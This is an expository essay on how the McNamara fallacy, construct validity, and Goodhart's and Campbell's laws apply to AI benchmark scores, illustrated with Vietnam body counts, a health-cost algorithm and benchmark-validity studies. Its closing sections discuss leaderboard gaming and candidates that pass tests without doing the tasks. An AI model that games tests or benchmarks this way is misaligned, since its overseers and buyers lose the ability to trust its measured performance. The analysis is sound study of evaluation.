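# How the McNamara fallacy differs from Goodhart's law and construct validity in AI evaluation

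## Benchmark scores and the McNamara fallacy

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers, developers and buyers use to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark might contain several hundred programming problems, each with tests that a correct program passes, and a system's score is the share of problems it solves. These scores are central to how companies release and market new models. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

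A score can mislead people in several ways, and discussions of AI often confuse three of them. The McNamara fallacy is making a decision while ignoring whatever no score covers. Construct validity fails when a score does not measure what it is supposed to measure. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law concern scores that once worked but may stop working when people gain by raising them. Distinguishing these problems matters in practice because they need different remedies. A more accurate test, for example, does not help a buyer who ignores everything outside the test.

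A benchmark's construct is the abstract quality its designers want to measure, such as reasoning, coding ability or safety. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so designers operationalise it by choosing concrete tasks and a scoring rule to stand in for it.

A little notation makes it easier to see where each error enters. Let V be the value of a system for some particular decision, and write

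V = m + u

Here m is the part of the value that the benchmark's designers set out to measure. The unmeasured part, u, is whatever else matters to the decision that no score in use covers, and it can be negative. The score, s, is an estimate of m. Adding m and u is a simplification, since in real systems the two can interact and few buyers could put both on one scale, but the sum is enough for the argument.

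### A hospital chooses a note-writer

Suppose a hospital must choose between two AI assistants that listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. A benchmark of recorded consultations gives each assistant a score, s, for how completely and correctly it writes down what the doctor and patient said. Actual performance on this task, m, is 9 for assistant A and 8 for assistant B. The benchmark is accurate, so s equals m for both, and neither developer has trained on the test recordings or otherwise gamed the result.

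On the ward, A's drafts are so smooth that tired doctors sign them without reading them, and its occasional mistakes enter the medical record, so its u is −4. B flags passages where its confidence is low, and doctors check those, so its u is 1. Adding u to the scores makes A worth 5 and B worth 9. A buyer who leaves u out picks A and loses four points of value, even though there is nothing wrong with the score itself.

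Although the numbers are invented, the kind of harm is real. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many of the most consequential failures of deployed AI are plausible rather than spectacular. Their perspective piece presents no new data, but it draws on experiments in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations and adding explanations did not reliably help. They also stress that a system can pass single-exchange tests and still become unsafe over a long conversation. Even an accurate benchmark would miss both problems if it graded drafts one at a time.

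Ignoring u does not always lead to the wrong choice. When A has the higher m, dropping u reverses the true ranking only if

u(B) − u(A) > m(A) − m(B)

In the hospital, the left side is 5 and the right side is 1. If A had led the benchmark by six points, the careless buyer would have picked the better assistant by luck.

### Yankelovich's four steps

The name "McNamara fallacy" comes from Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist and pollster, who used it in "The New Odds", a speech to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York on October 15, 1971. He praised Robert McNamara's quantitative style of management, then turned to its weakness. Yankelovich explained that people facing a complex problem full of intangibles decide to measure only the aspects that are easy to quantify, either because the others are difficult to measure or because they assume the others can't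 be very important or don't exist. *Sales Management* published the argument a month later, and Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the central passages.

Yankelovich then broke the slide into four steps:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is "ok as far as it goes".
2. Disregard the rest, or "give it an arbitrary quantitative value". This is "artificial and misleading".
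3. Presume that what is hard to measure isn't very important. This is "blindness".
4. Say that what is hard to measure doesn't exist. This is "suicide".

The hospital was right to take the first step, which is to obtain s. The trouble starts at the second step, which has two forms. A buyer can leave u out of the sum, or can enter a figure with no basis, such as "user satisfaction: 7 out of 10" when nobody has asked a user. The made-up figure may be more dangerous, because the finished spreadsheet has no blank cell to prompt a question. At the third step the buyer comes to believe that u is small, and at the fourth that u does not exist.

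### The body count

McNamara was US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, and had first made his name using statistics to help manage Army Air Forces operations in the Second World War. A story in Rufus Phillips's book *Why Vietnam Matters* (2008) has become the standard illustration of the fallacy. Early in 1962, McNamara was listing measures for tracking the war in Vietnam. Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general, told him the list lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale replied that it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara erased the entry and remarked sarcastically that it could not be measured.

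The count of enemy dead was on the list, and it came to stand for the whole approach. *In Retrospect*, McNamara's 1995 memoir with VanDemark, explains why. General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, was fighting a war of attrition and hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose more soldiers than it could sustain. To judge how near that point was, Westmoreland needed to know how many soldiers the enemy was losing and how many losses it could sustain. Body counts gave an estimate of the enemy's losses, but they couldn't measure how many deaths its leaders and soldiers were prepared to accept, which partly determined the losses it could sustain.

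The body count also did not measure how the killing affected support for the South Vietnamese government. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) describes Operation Speedy Express, in which a division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. The gap suggests that many of the dead were unarmed. Officials working to win over the villages were furious because the operation undid years of their work. Ewell was promoted to a higher command. In the notation used here, the army rewarded a large m and ignored a badly negative u.

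Many of the counts were also false. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and 64% completed it. Of those, 61% called the body counts "often inflated" and 55% thought the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress, as Frank Jones recounts in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. Officers had reason to inflate the counts, because a commander who failed to report high ones hurt his chances of promotion, according to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of the war. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later led US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, remembered inventing a figure of 250 to get superiors off the radio.

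Inflation under reward belongs with Goodhart's law, though, and its part in the failure is easy to overstate. *The War in Numbers* argues that the total of enemy losses may not have been exaggerated, because the invented bodies roughly balanced the real ones that nobody could count: soldiers killed by distant shelling and bombing, dead of disease, or carried off by their comrades. Askonas, who relies largely on the historian Greg Daddis, puts the error in the total at no more than fifteen or twenty percent. He thinks headquarters gravely misjudged how many casualties the enemy would accept, and how far the enemy could control its own losses by declining to fight. If that is right, s was fairly close to m at the top of the command, and more honest counting would not have rescued the strategy.

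The war also provides an example of the arbitrary number in Yankelovich's second step. In January 1966 the US command in Saigon put the number of communist political and administrative personnel in South Vietnam at 39,175, and kept that figure until October 1967. Its figure for guerrillas and militia reached 112,760 in May 1966 and also stayed the same until October 1967. These were the people closest to the struggle for the villages, and *The War in Numbers* concludes that the figures "did not really deserve even to be called guesses". The command still included the figures in the total for enemy strength that it gave to the press.

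In response to the charge that McNamara was obsessed with numbers, McNamara and VanDemark grant that some things cannot be quantified, "honor and beauty, for example", but insist that "things you can count, you ought to count". This is Yankelovich's first step, and it is unobjectionable. Their examples are odd, though, because the item Lansdale had wanted on the list, unlike honor or beauty, bore directly on who would win. Their memoir also concedes that the reports were often misleading.

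Historians have also questioned other parts of the popular story. A guerrilla war offers few front lines or captured cities by which to judge progress, so some reliance on statistics was probably inevitable. *The War in Numbers* suggests that the military would not have been much less statistical without McNamara, and its briefings stayed heavily numerical long after he left. Askonas counts more than 180 metrics in use at headquarters. From 1967 they included a system that graded every known hamlet in South Vietnam on security and on conditions such as health care and schooling, which was at least an attempt to measure part of Lansdale's x-factor. These corrections are fair, but they don't rule out the McNamara fallacy, because 180 metrics can all miss the same thing.

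McNamara's own record fits the label poorly in other respects. He led planning for a withdrawal in 1962 and 1963, and later doubted the value of the bombing and the ground troops that he recommended in public. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau showed that the war was going badly, using the kind of statistics McNamara trusted. He was furious and asked the Secretary of State to make sure the bureau did nothing like that again, a reaction that did not come from too much faith in numbers.

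### Where exactly the error lies

The fallacy is still a real error, despite the doubts about McNamara himself. People commit it when they decide as if what is not measured did not matter or did not exist. It is therefore an error in a decision, not a flaw in a measuring instrument. A second hospital might read the same benchmark scores, but also try both assistants on a ward for two weeks and talk to the doctors before buying B. Only the first hospital commits the fallacy, even though both use the same benchmark.

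Deciding on numbers alone is also sound when there is reason to think u is small or about the same for every option, because ranking by m then gives the same order as ranking by V. A hospital comparing two versions of one assistant that have the same interface and flag doubt in the same way can reasonably choose by benchmark score. But buying nothing is usually an option too. If both assistants had u = −10, the unmeasured parts would cancel in the comparison and A would still come out ahead, even though the hospital ought to buy neither. The belief that u is small also needs evidence, and the lack of a measurement doesn't provide it.

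### Gaps in AI benchmarks

An early use of the term in AI concerns recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products. In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (2020), Dietmar Jannach and Christine Bauer wrote that their own field relied almost exclusively on computational measures such as prediction accuracy because these are easier to obtain than other kinds of evidence. They objected that the field treated small gains in accuracy as progress when nobody knew whether those gains made systems better in practice. The mistake lay in the field's collective decision about which research to value.

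*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough picture of what AI safety benchmarks leave out. It reviews 210 of them and sorts them with the "Rumsfeld matrix", a risk-management grid that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | verified risks that people already monitor, such as biased answers or familiar tricks for evading safeguards | 170 |
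| Known unknowns | behaviour that researchers anticipate but do not yet fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | problems documented in theory or in other research, but not picked up in safety practice | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

81% of the benchmarks cover risks that their designers had defined in advance. The "unknown knowns" row includes the loss of performance when a system meets data unlike its training data, which machine-learning researchers have studied at length but safety tests seldom cover. Yu and colleagues also recommend that every benchmark state which risks it covers and which it excludes. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, about a third, explicitly specified such risks.

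None of this shows that anyone has committed the McNamara fallacy. The review surveys instruments, and a gap in their coverage only makes the fallacy possible. A company commits it if it assumes the gap contains no risks, for instance by releasing a model as "safe" because it passed tests drawn almost wholly from the top row of the table. Some of the imbalance also arises because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, which suits risks that someone can describe beforehand, so the count of 2 in the bottom row is hardly surprising. Companies can look for unforeseen risks in other ways, such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. A developer who also relies on these methods may be taking u into account without having a score for it.

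The same review contains a closer match to Yankelovich's second step. Of the 210 benchmarks, 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, often on a scale such as 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in only 14. The levels in the other 22 were based on the designers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or had no stated justification. Severity plainly matters to a decision about release, and these benchmarks use a number to represent it, but in those 22 cases it is hard to say what a 3 means or whether the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 5.

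### The objection that anything can be measured

Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, argues that anything can be measured. In *How to Measure Anything* (2007), he counts any observation that reduces uncertainty about a quantity as a measurement, even if it is inexact. On this view, people call something immeasurable when they have not tried to measure it, and the earliest measurements are the most valuable because they remove the most uncertainty. If Hubbard is right, the qualities that evaluations leave out could be measured, and calling them intangible excuses people from trying.

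Yu and colleagues show how part of u can be measured. Refusal scores leave out how often people make each kind of request, which can be estimated from real conversations with chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests concerning self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, requests involving hate or toxicity were nearly three times as common as those concerning self-harm. Multiplying the share of requests the model did not refuse by how common such requests are gives an estimated exposure about six times as high for hate as for self-harm.

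All of this is compatible with Yankelovich's account of the fallacy, which requires only that some things be hard to measure, not impossible. A researcher might be able to measure them by next year, but the hospital has to choose this month, when some of what matters will still have no score. The second step also shows why Hubbard's claim does not justify filling in every cell. By Hubbard's own standard, a number that no observation supports, such as the frozen 39,175, is not a measurement, because it does not reduce anyone's uncertainty.

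Muller (2018) argues in *The Tyranny of Metrics* that organisations depend on qualities, such as mentoring and cooperating with colleagues, that people can judge but no standardised measurement captures. Hubbard would presumably reply that a careful judgement is itself an observation and can be given a range. This disagreement changes little for the hospital, because the buyer stops treating u as zero once the decision takes account of the head nurse's opinion of assistant A, whether that opinion is written as a paragraph or as "between −6 and −2".

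## Construct validity, or whether a benchmark measures what it names

We assumed that the hospital's benchmark was perfect, so s equalled m. We can't assume this of real benchmarks, because m is a construct and nobody has a second, independent measurement of it to compare with the score. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests in the 1950s, and AI researchers who write about validity today mostly borrow their answer.

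### Validity belongs to a claim

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members explained its main new idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Many tests have a criterion, which is an outcome the tester cares about. For example, an employer who has applicants arrange blocks wants to know whether the score predicts good work, and can check by correlating scores with job performance. Tests of anxiety and hostility have no such criterion. Cronbach and Meehl called for construct validation whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that no agreed procedure fully defines.

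In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. But if a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations are possible. X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. The anxiety interpretation becomes more plausible, and the ambition one less so, if X also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

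The psychologist defends an interpretation of the test, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score reasonably supports the claim that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call validity "always a matter of degree". Construct validity is therefore the degree to which a test's score supports claims about the construct that the test's designers say it measures.

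Reliability is a different property. A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when someone repeats it on a thing that has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with over 26 years' experience, whose school district rated teachers with a statistical model based on changes in pupils' test scores. The model gave Clifford 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's skill is very unlikely to change that much in a year. Roughly speaking,

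s = m + bias + noise

Averaging many measurements reduces noise, which varies from one measurement to the next, but not bias, which is the same every time. Clifford's scores were noisy and may also have been biased. A benchmark with a faulty answer key can instead be consistently wrong, giving a model nearly the same incorrect score on every run. A bias that is equal for all systems doesn't change their ranking, but few benchmarks come with any guarantee that their bias is equal.

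### Seven ways to check

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies each to an imaginary benchmark of competition mathematics problems whose designers say it measures mathematical reasoning.

| Aspect | Question | For the mathematics benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Models that mathematicians find useful should not come last. |
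| Content | Do the tasks cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A set without geometry leaves out part of the subject. Long, wordy problems also test reading. |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Another good mathematics benchmark should rank the models in much the same order. |
| Discriminant | Do they agree less with measures of other constructs? | A history quiz should rank the models rather differently. |
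| Predictive | Do they predict related things that are not in the test? | Engineers should find fewer errors in the calculations of higher-scoring models. |
| Hypothesis | Do they bear out what researchers expect of the construct? | If long chains of reasoning are harder, scores should fall as problems need more steps. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Developers may concentrate on olympiad problems and neglect other kinds of reasoning. |

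The last row overlaps with Campbell's law, because developers who neglect other work to raise a score are responding to pressure. Theorists also disagree about where content validity belongs. Cronbach and Meehl and Salaudeen and colleagues place it beside construct validity, while Jacobs and Wallach place it under construct validity.

Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if one of them is already known to be sound. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending will tend to agree if both treat arrests as a record of crimes, and this agreement will hide their shared flaw. Predictive checks avoid this problem when the outcome is something people care about directly, but *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely comparing benchmarks with the results of deployment.

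### When cost stood in for need

Jacobs and Wallach also give the example of US health systems that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need care most. Need is a construct, and many of the algorithms substitute cost for it, using the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care will cost.

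*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients have less access to care, so the US health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. The algorithm therefore gave a sick Black patient the same score as a healthier White one.

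Black patients made up about 12% of the people in the study and 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra help. This share was low given how much sicker they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share to 46.5%.

Several of the seven checks would have exposed the problem. Cost fails the content check because it reflects access to care as well as need, and it fails the prediction check because patients with equal predicted costs did not have equal health. The usual check in machine learning, whether the algorithm predicts its chosen outcome on new data, would have missed the problem because the algorithm could predict cost well. In the notation used here, s was a fair measure of cost, while m was need. The case shows that construct validity can fail without the McNamara fallacy or Goodhart's law. The health systems wanted to find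 need, so they had not decided it didn't matter, and nobody had to game the score for it to go wrong.

### What benchmark designers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how much the designers of language-model benchmarks consider validity. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

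Of these papers, 78.2% define what their benchmark measures, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks rest on a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offer evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers counted generously and could accept a designer's suggestion that the benchmark better captured what users want. Only 16.0% use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Leaving these out mainly affects reliability, because without them a reader cannot tell a two-point lead from noise.

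The percentages are less exact than they look. When second reviewers coded a sample of 46 papers, agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review includes no papers later than 2024 and misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also measures only what designers write down, and whether they argue that a benchmark is valid doesn't determine whether it is.

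Bean and colleagues closely examine GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems that its designers also described as useful for probing informal reasoning. They judge it "generally valid" for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics, but ask for greater clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning. Their caution seems right. A model can miss a problem by misreading it, reasoning badly or making an arithmetic mistake, and the score doesn't distinguish these errors. A score of 90% can therefore be strong evidence of ability in school mathematics but weak evidence of logical reasoning. Even the narrower claim needs care, because models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination.

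### Testing the labels with statistics

Researchers cannot tell whether two "reasoning" benchmarks measure the same thing just by reading papers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) investigated this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They labelled each benchmark with a broad concept, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They then excluded four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four whose results depended on answer formatting. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two rankings of models agreed. Benchmarks that share a concept should agree closely with one another and less closely with benchmarks of other concepts.

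Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same ability agreed well, but they did a poor job of separating different abilities. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in similar orders, but a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed just as well. Many safety benchmarks disagreed with others meant to measure the same thing. Within refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks was frequently near zero or negative.

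Desai and colleagues also examined the models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they asked how much better they could predict right and wrong answers by giving a model a separate ability for each benchmark instead of one ability for both. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average gains were small:

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
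|---|---|
| Two on the same capability | 0.012 |
| Two on the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on reasoning, one on knowledge | 0.011 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks from each other. Over-refusal (declining harmless requests), however, was distinct from refusal. This is a success for both the method and the benchmarks, because designers introduced over-refusal tests to catch a fault that refusal tests don't detect.

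Desai and colleagues found that, among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified scoring formats only by whether a language model did the grading, a shared concept no longer helped predict similar rankings.

BBQ, a benchmark meant to test for social bias with short, ambiguous stories, seems to be mislabeled. In one story, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct reply is that the story doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval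 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

Correlations alone cannot establish or rule out validity. Desai and colleagues note that the Apgar score, which doctors give to newborn babies, combines five signs that need not rise and fall together, and the same may be true of the parts of safety. Accurate measures of different concepts can also correlate strongly, as measurements of height and arm length do. Similarly, models that know more may reason better, and the study did not remove the effect of general ability.

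Kearns (2025), who also co-wrote the review of 445 benchmarks, tried to deal with that general ability in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles ranging from parsing logical expressions to spotting sarcasm. Using factor analysis, a technique for finding a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, Kearns found a single factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was mostly a proxy for model size.

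Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model" that lets an AI model's size influence its capabilities and assumes that scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It found three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns attributes this change to the correction for size, but a version with the S-shaped curve and no correction produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably explains most of the change. Size also accounted for only about 47% of the differences between models on the original factor, so that factor was more than a proxy for size.

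Good capability estimates should also predict scores on tasks that were not used to produce them. Kearns withheld each task in turn, used the lowest 80% of its scores to fit their relationship to the estimated capabilities, and predicted the rest. The new model beat an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.156 against 1.473. This difference in error is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. The abstract reports higher accuracy without mentioning the lack of significance.

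The thesis therefore does not yet provide a reliable way to extract separate capabilities from scores. But its first finding is consistent with the results of Desai and colleagues. Models that score higher on one capability benchmark tend to score higher on others, so a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is better evidence of general capability than of reasoning ability in particular.

### Whether the McNamara fallacy is only a gap in content

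If a valid benchmark has to cover everything it should, the McNamara fallacy may seem to be just one kind of validity failure. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka, 2025) treats it that way. The paper describes construct validity as measuring what matters for real-world applications, and lists Yankelovich's four steps under that heading. Its examples include benchmarks that score how accurately a model predicts a material's properties but ignore whether anybody can make the material. On this view, such a benchmark lacks content validity because it omits part of what matters, and the fallacy hardly needs a separate name.

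Alampara and colleagues don't argue for that conclusion, but it would follow if the construct were V, everything that matters to a decision. Any u would then be a gap in what the benchmark should measure. But the materials benchmark has a narrower construct, the accuracy of property predictions, and might measure it perfectly. A company that bets on a material nobody can synthesise has overlooked u, and more property predictions would not have helped. The hospital that bought assistant A was in the same position. Treating V as the construct would also make almost every benchmark invalid, since V differs between buyers and no fixed set of tasks could cover what matters to all of them.

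A better argument for the reduction is that, if validity belongs to claims, the hospital's purchase rested on the claim that A was the better buy, which the score did not support. Salaudeen and colleagues do count decisions among claims, and the argument fairly describes the mistake of a buyer who takes the score as a measure of overall worth. But a buyer can read the score correctly and still commit the fallacy. A manager might tell the meeting that the benchmark covers only the accuracy of the notes, then choose A because nothing else has a number. The manager's mistake is to treat u as zero, and McNamara made the same mistake without any score when he erased Lansdale's x-factor.

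The two errors can occur together when a narrow test has a broad name. Suppose a benchmark called "safety" counts how often a model refuses single harmful requests. Harm that builds up over a long conversation is part of safety as most people understand the word, so the benchmark has poor content validity. It also invites the McNamara fallacy, because "safety: 95%" gives a buyer little reason to ask what is missing. Renaming it "refusal of single harmful requests" would fix the validity problem without changing any tasks. Long conversations would then belong to u instead of m, and a buyer who still ignored them would commit the McNamara fallacy even though the score was valid.

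## Goodhart's and Campbell's laws, or what pressure does to a measure

A benchmark can support its designers' claims at release and fail to support them a year later, even if its tasks stay the same. In the meantime, developers may have used selection, training and rewards to raise the score. Pressure here means any selection, training or reward that favours higher scores, and a target is a score that people try to raise or that training optimises.

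### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. It holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". According to his own account, reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to choose the one that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these links between money and income had broken down, and the chosen measures fared worst. Goodhart meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation.

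The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording comes from Strathern (1997), an anthropologist's article on audits of British universities, although *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin a year earlier. The popular version turns Goodhart's claim about a relationship between two quantities into a claim about a single measure. It also drops "tend to", which makes the claim too strong.

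Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a broader claim in 1976. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' test gains, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test questions. In another, officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some that the burglar had not committed.

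Goodhart's law describes a measure losing its value, while Campbell's law also covers damage to the thing being measured. The false confessions made the crime figures less accurate and the justice system less just. In *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, the blogger alexwlchan quotes Cat Hicks's remark that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. Campbell also helped to build the theory of validity. His 1959 paper with Donald Fiske introduced convergent and discriminant validation, two of the seven checks that Jacobs and Wallach list.

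### How the link between score and goal breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional mechanism, a score is the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scorer also selects for lucky noise. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena, a website that rates chatbots by visitors' votes. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained 17 points by luck.

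The extremal variant occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to like what it has already shown. The test used to choose the system's settings underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings, test scores and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting with the highest test score (61,099) gave a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best setting reached 56,539.

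In the causal variant, someone intervenes to raise the score and changes its relationship to the goal. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users, their win rates against a model from Meta were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The training therefore improved performance on Arena prompts but not on MMLU, although it may still have made the model better at conversation, which MMLU does not test. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, adds in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

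The adversarial variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider the closest to Campbell's law, needs a second party with its own goals. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. A news article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, gives a possible reason: Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one available to users. Whether a case is causal or adversarial can depend on who relies on the score. A developer who trains on test-like prompts and trusts the result misleads only itself, but the case becomes adversarial if a buyer relies on that result.

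### The best of 27

The regressional variant is simple enough to work out exactly. Let s = m + e, where e is the error in the score, and let m and e be independent normal variables (bell curves) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Quality and error then contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any candidate's score is m:

E[m | s] = s/2

The table gives the expected results when a developer tests several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

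| Candidates tested | Winner's score, s | Winner's quality, m | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winner's score overstates its quality by 1.4 with 27 candidates and by 2.3 with 1,000. Selection still helps, because m keeps rising. Taken literally, the popular version of Goodhart's law is false here, since the score is a target and is still useful to anyone who knows to halve it. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between score and quality among the remaining candidates approaches zero, but their average quality keeps increasing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern "benign".

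The same arithmetic applies to Goodhart's original case. The central banks picked whichever measure of money had looked steadiest, and its past steadiness was probably partly luck. Some of the later breakdown would then have happened even if nobody had tried to control anything.

### When large errors are common

The benign result depends on the bell curve, under which very large errors almost never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are rare but not negligible, so an extraordinary score is more likely to come from an extraordinary error than from extraordinary quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed the case where m lies between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of m. They proved that if the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than a bell curve's, stricter selection raises expected m up to a point and then becomes useless. If the error follows a power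 law, whose tail is heavier still, stricter selection raises expected m at first, then lowers it back to what a random choice would give. In one of their examples, this happened even though the error's standard deviation was only 1/256 of that of m.

In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that error is independent of quality. They studied a case with heavy-tailed errors in which low-quality candidates tend to have larger errors. Extreme selection then drives expected quality towards its lowest possible value, so the developer would do better to choose at random.

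Scores on most benchmarks run from 0% to 100%, which limits how large an error can be. But something similar happens if a few candidates find a way to pass the tests without doing the tasks. Suppose that, in the example above, one candidate in 1,000 has a trick that adds 10 to its score, and that such candidates are otherwise of average quality. The winner's expected m rises from about 1.4 with 27 candidates to 1.6 with 100, but falls to 1.0 with 1,000, because a group that large usually includes a candidate with the trick, which almost always wins.

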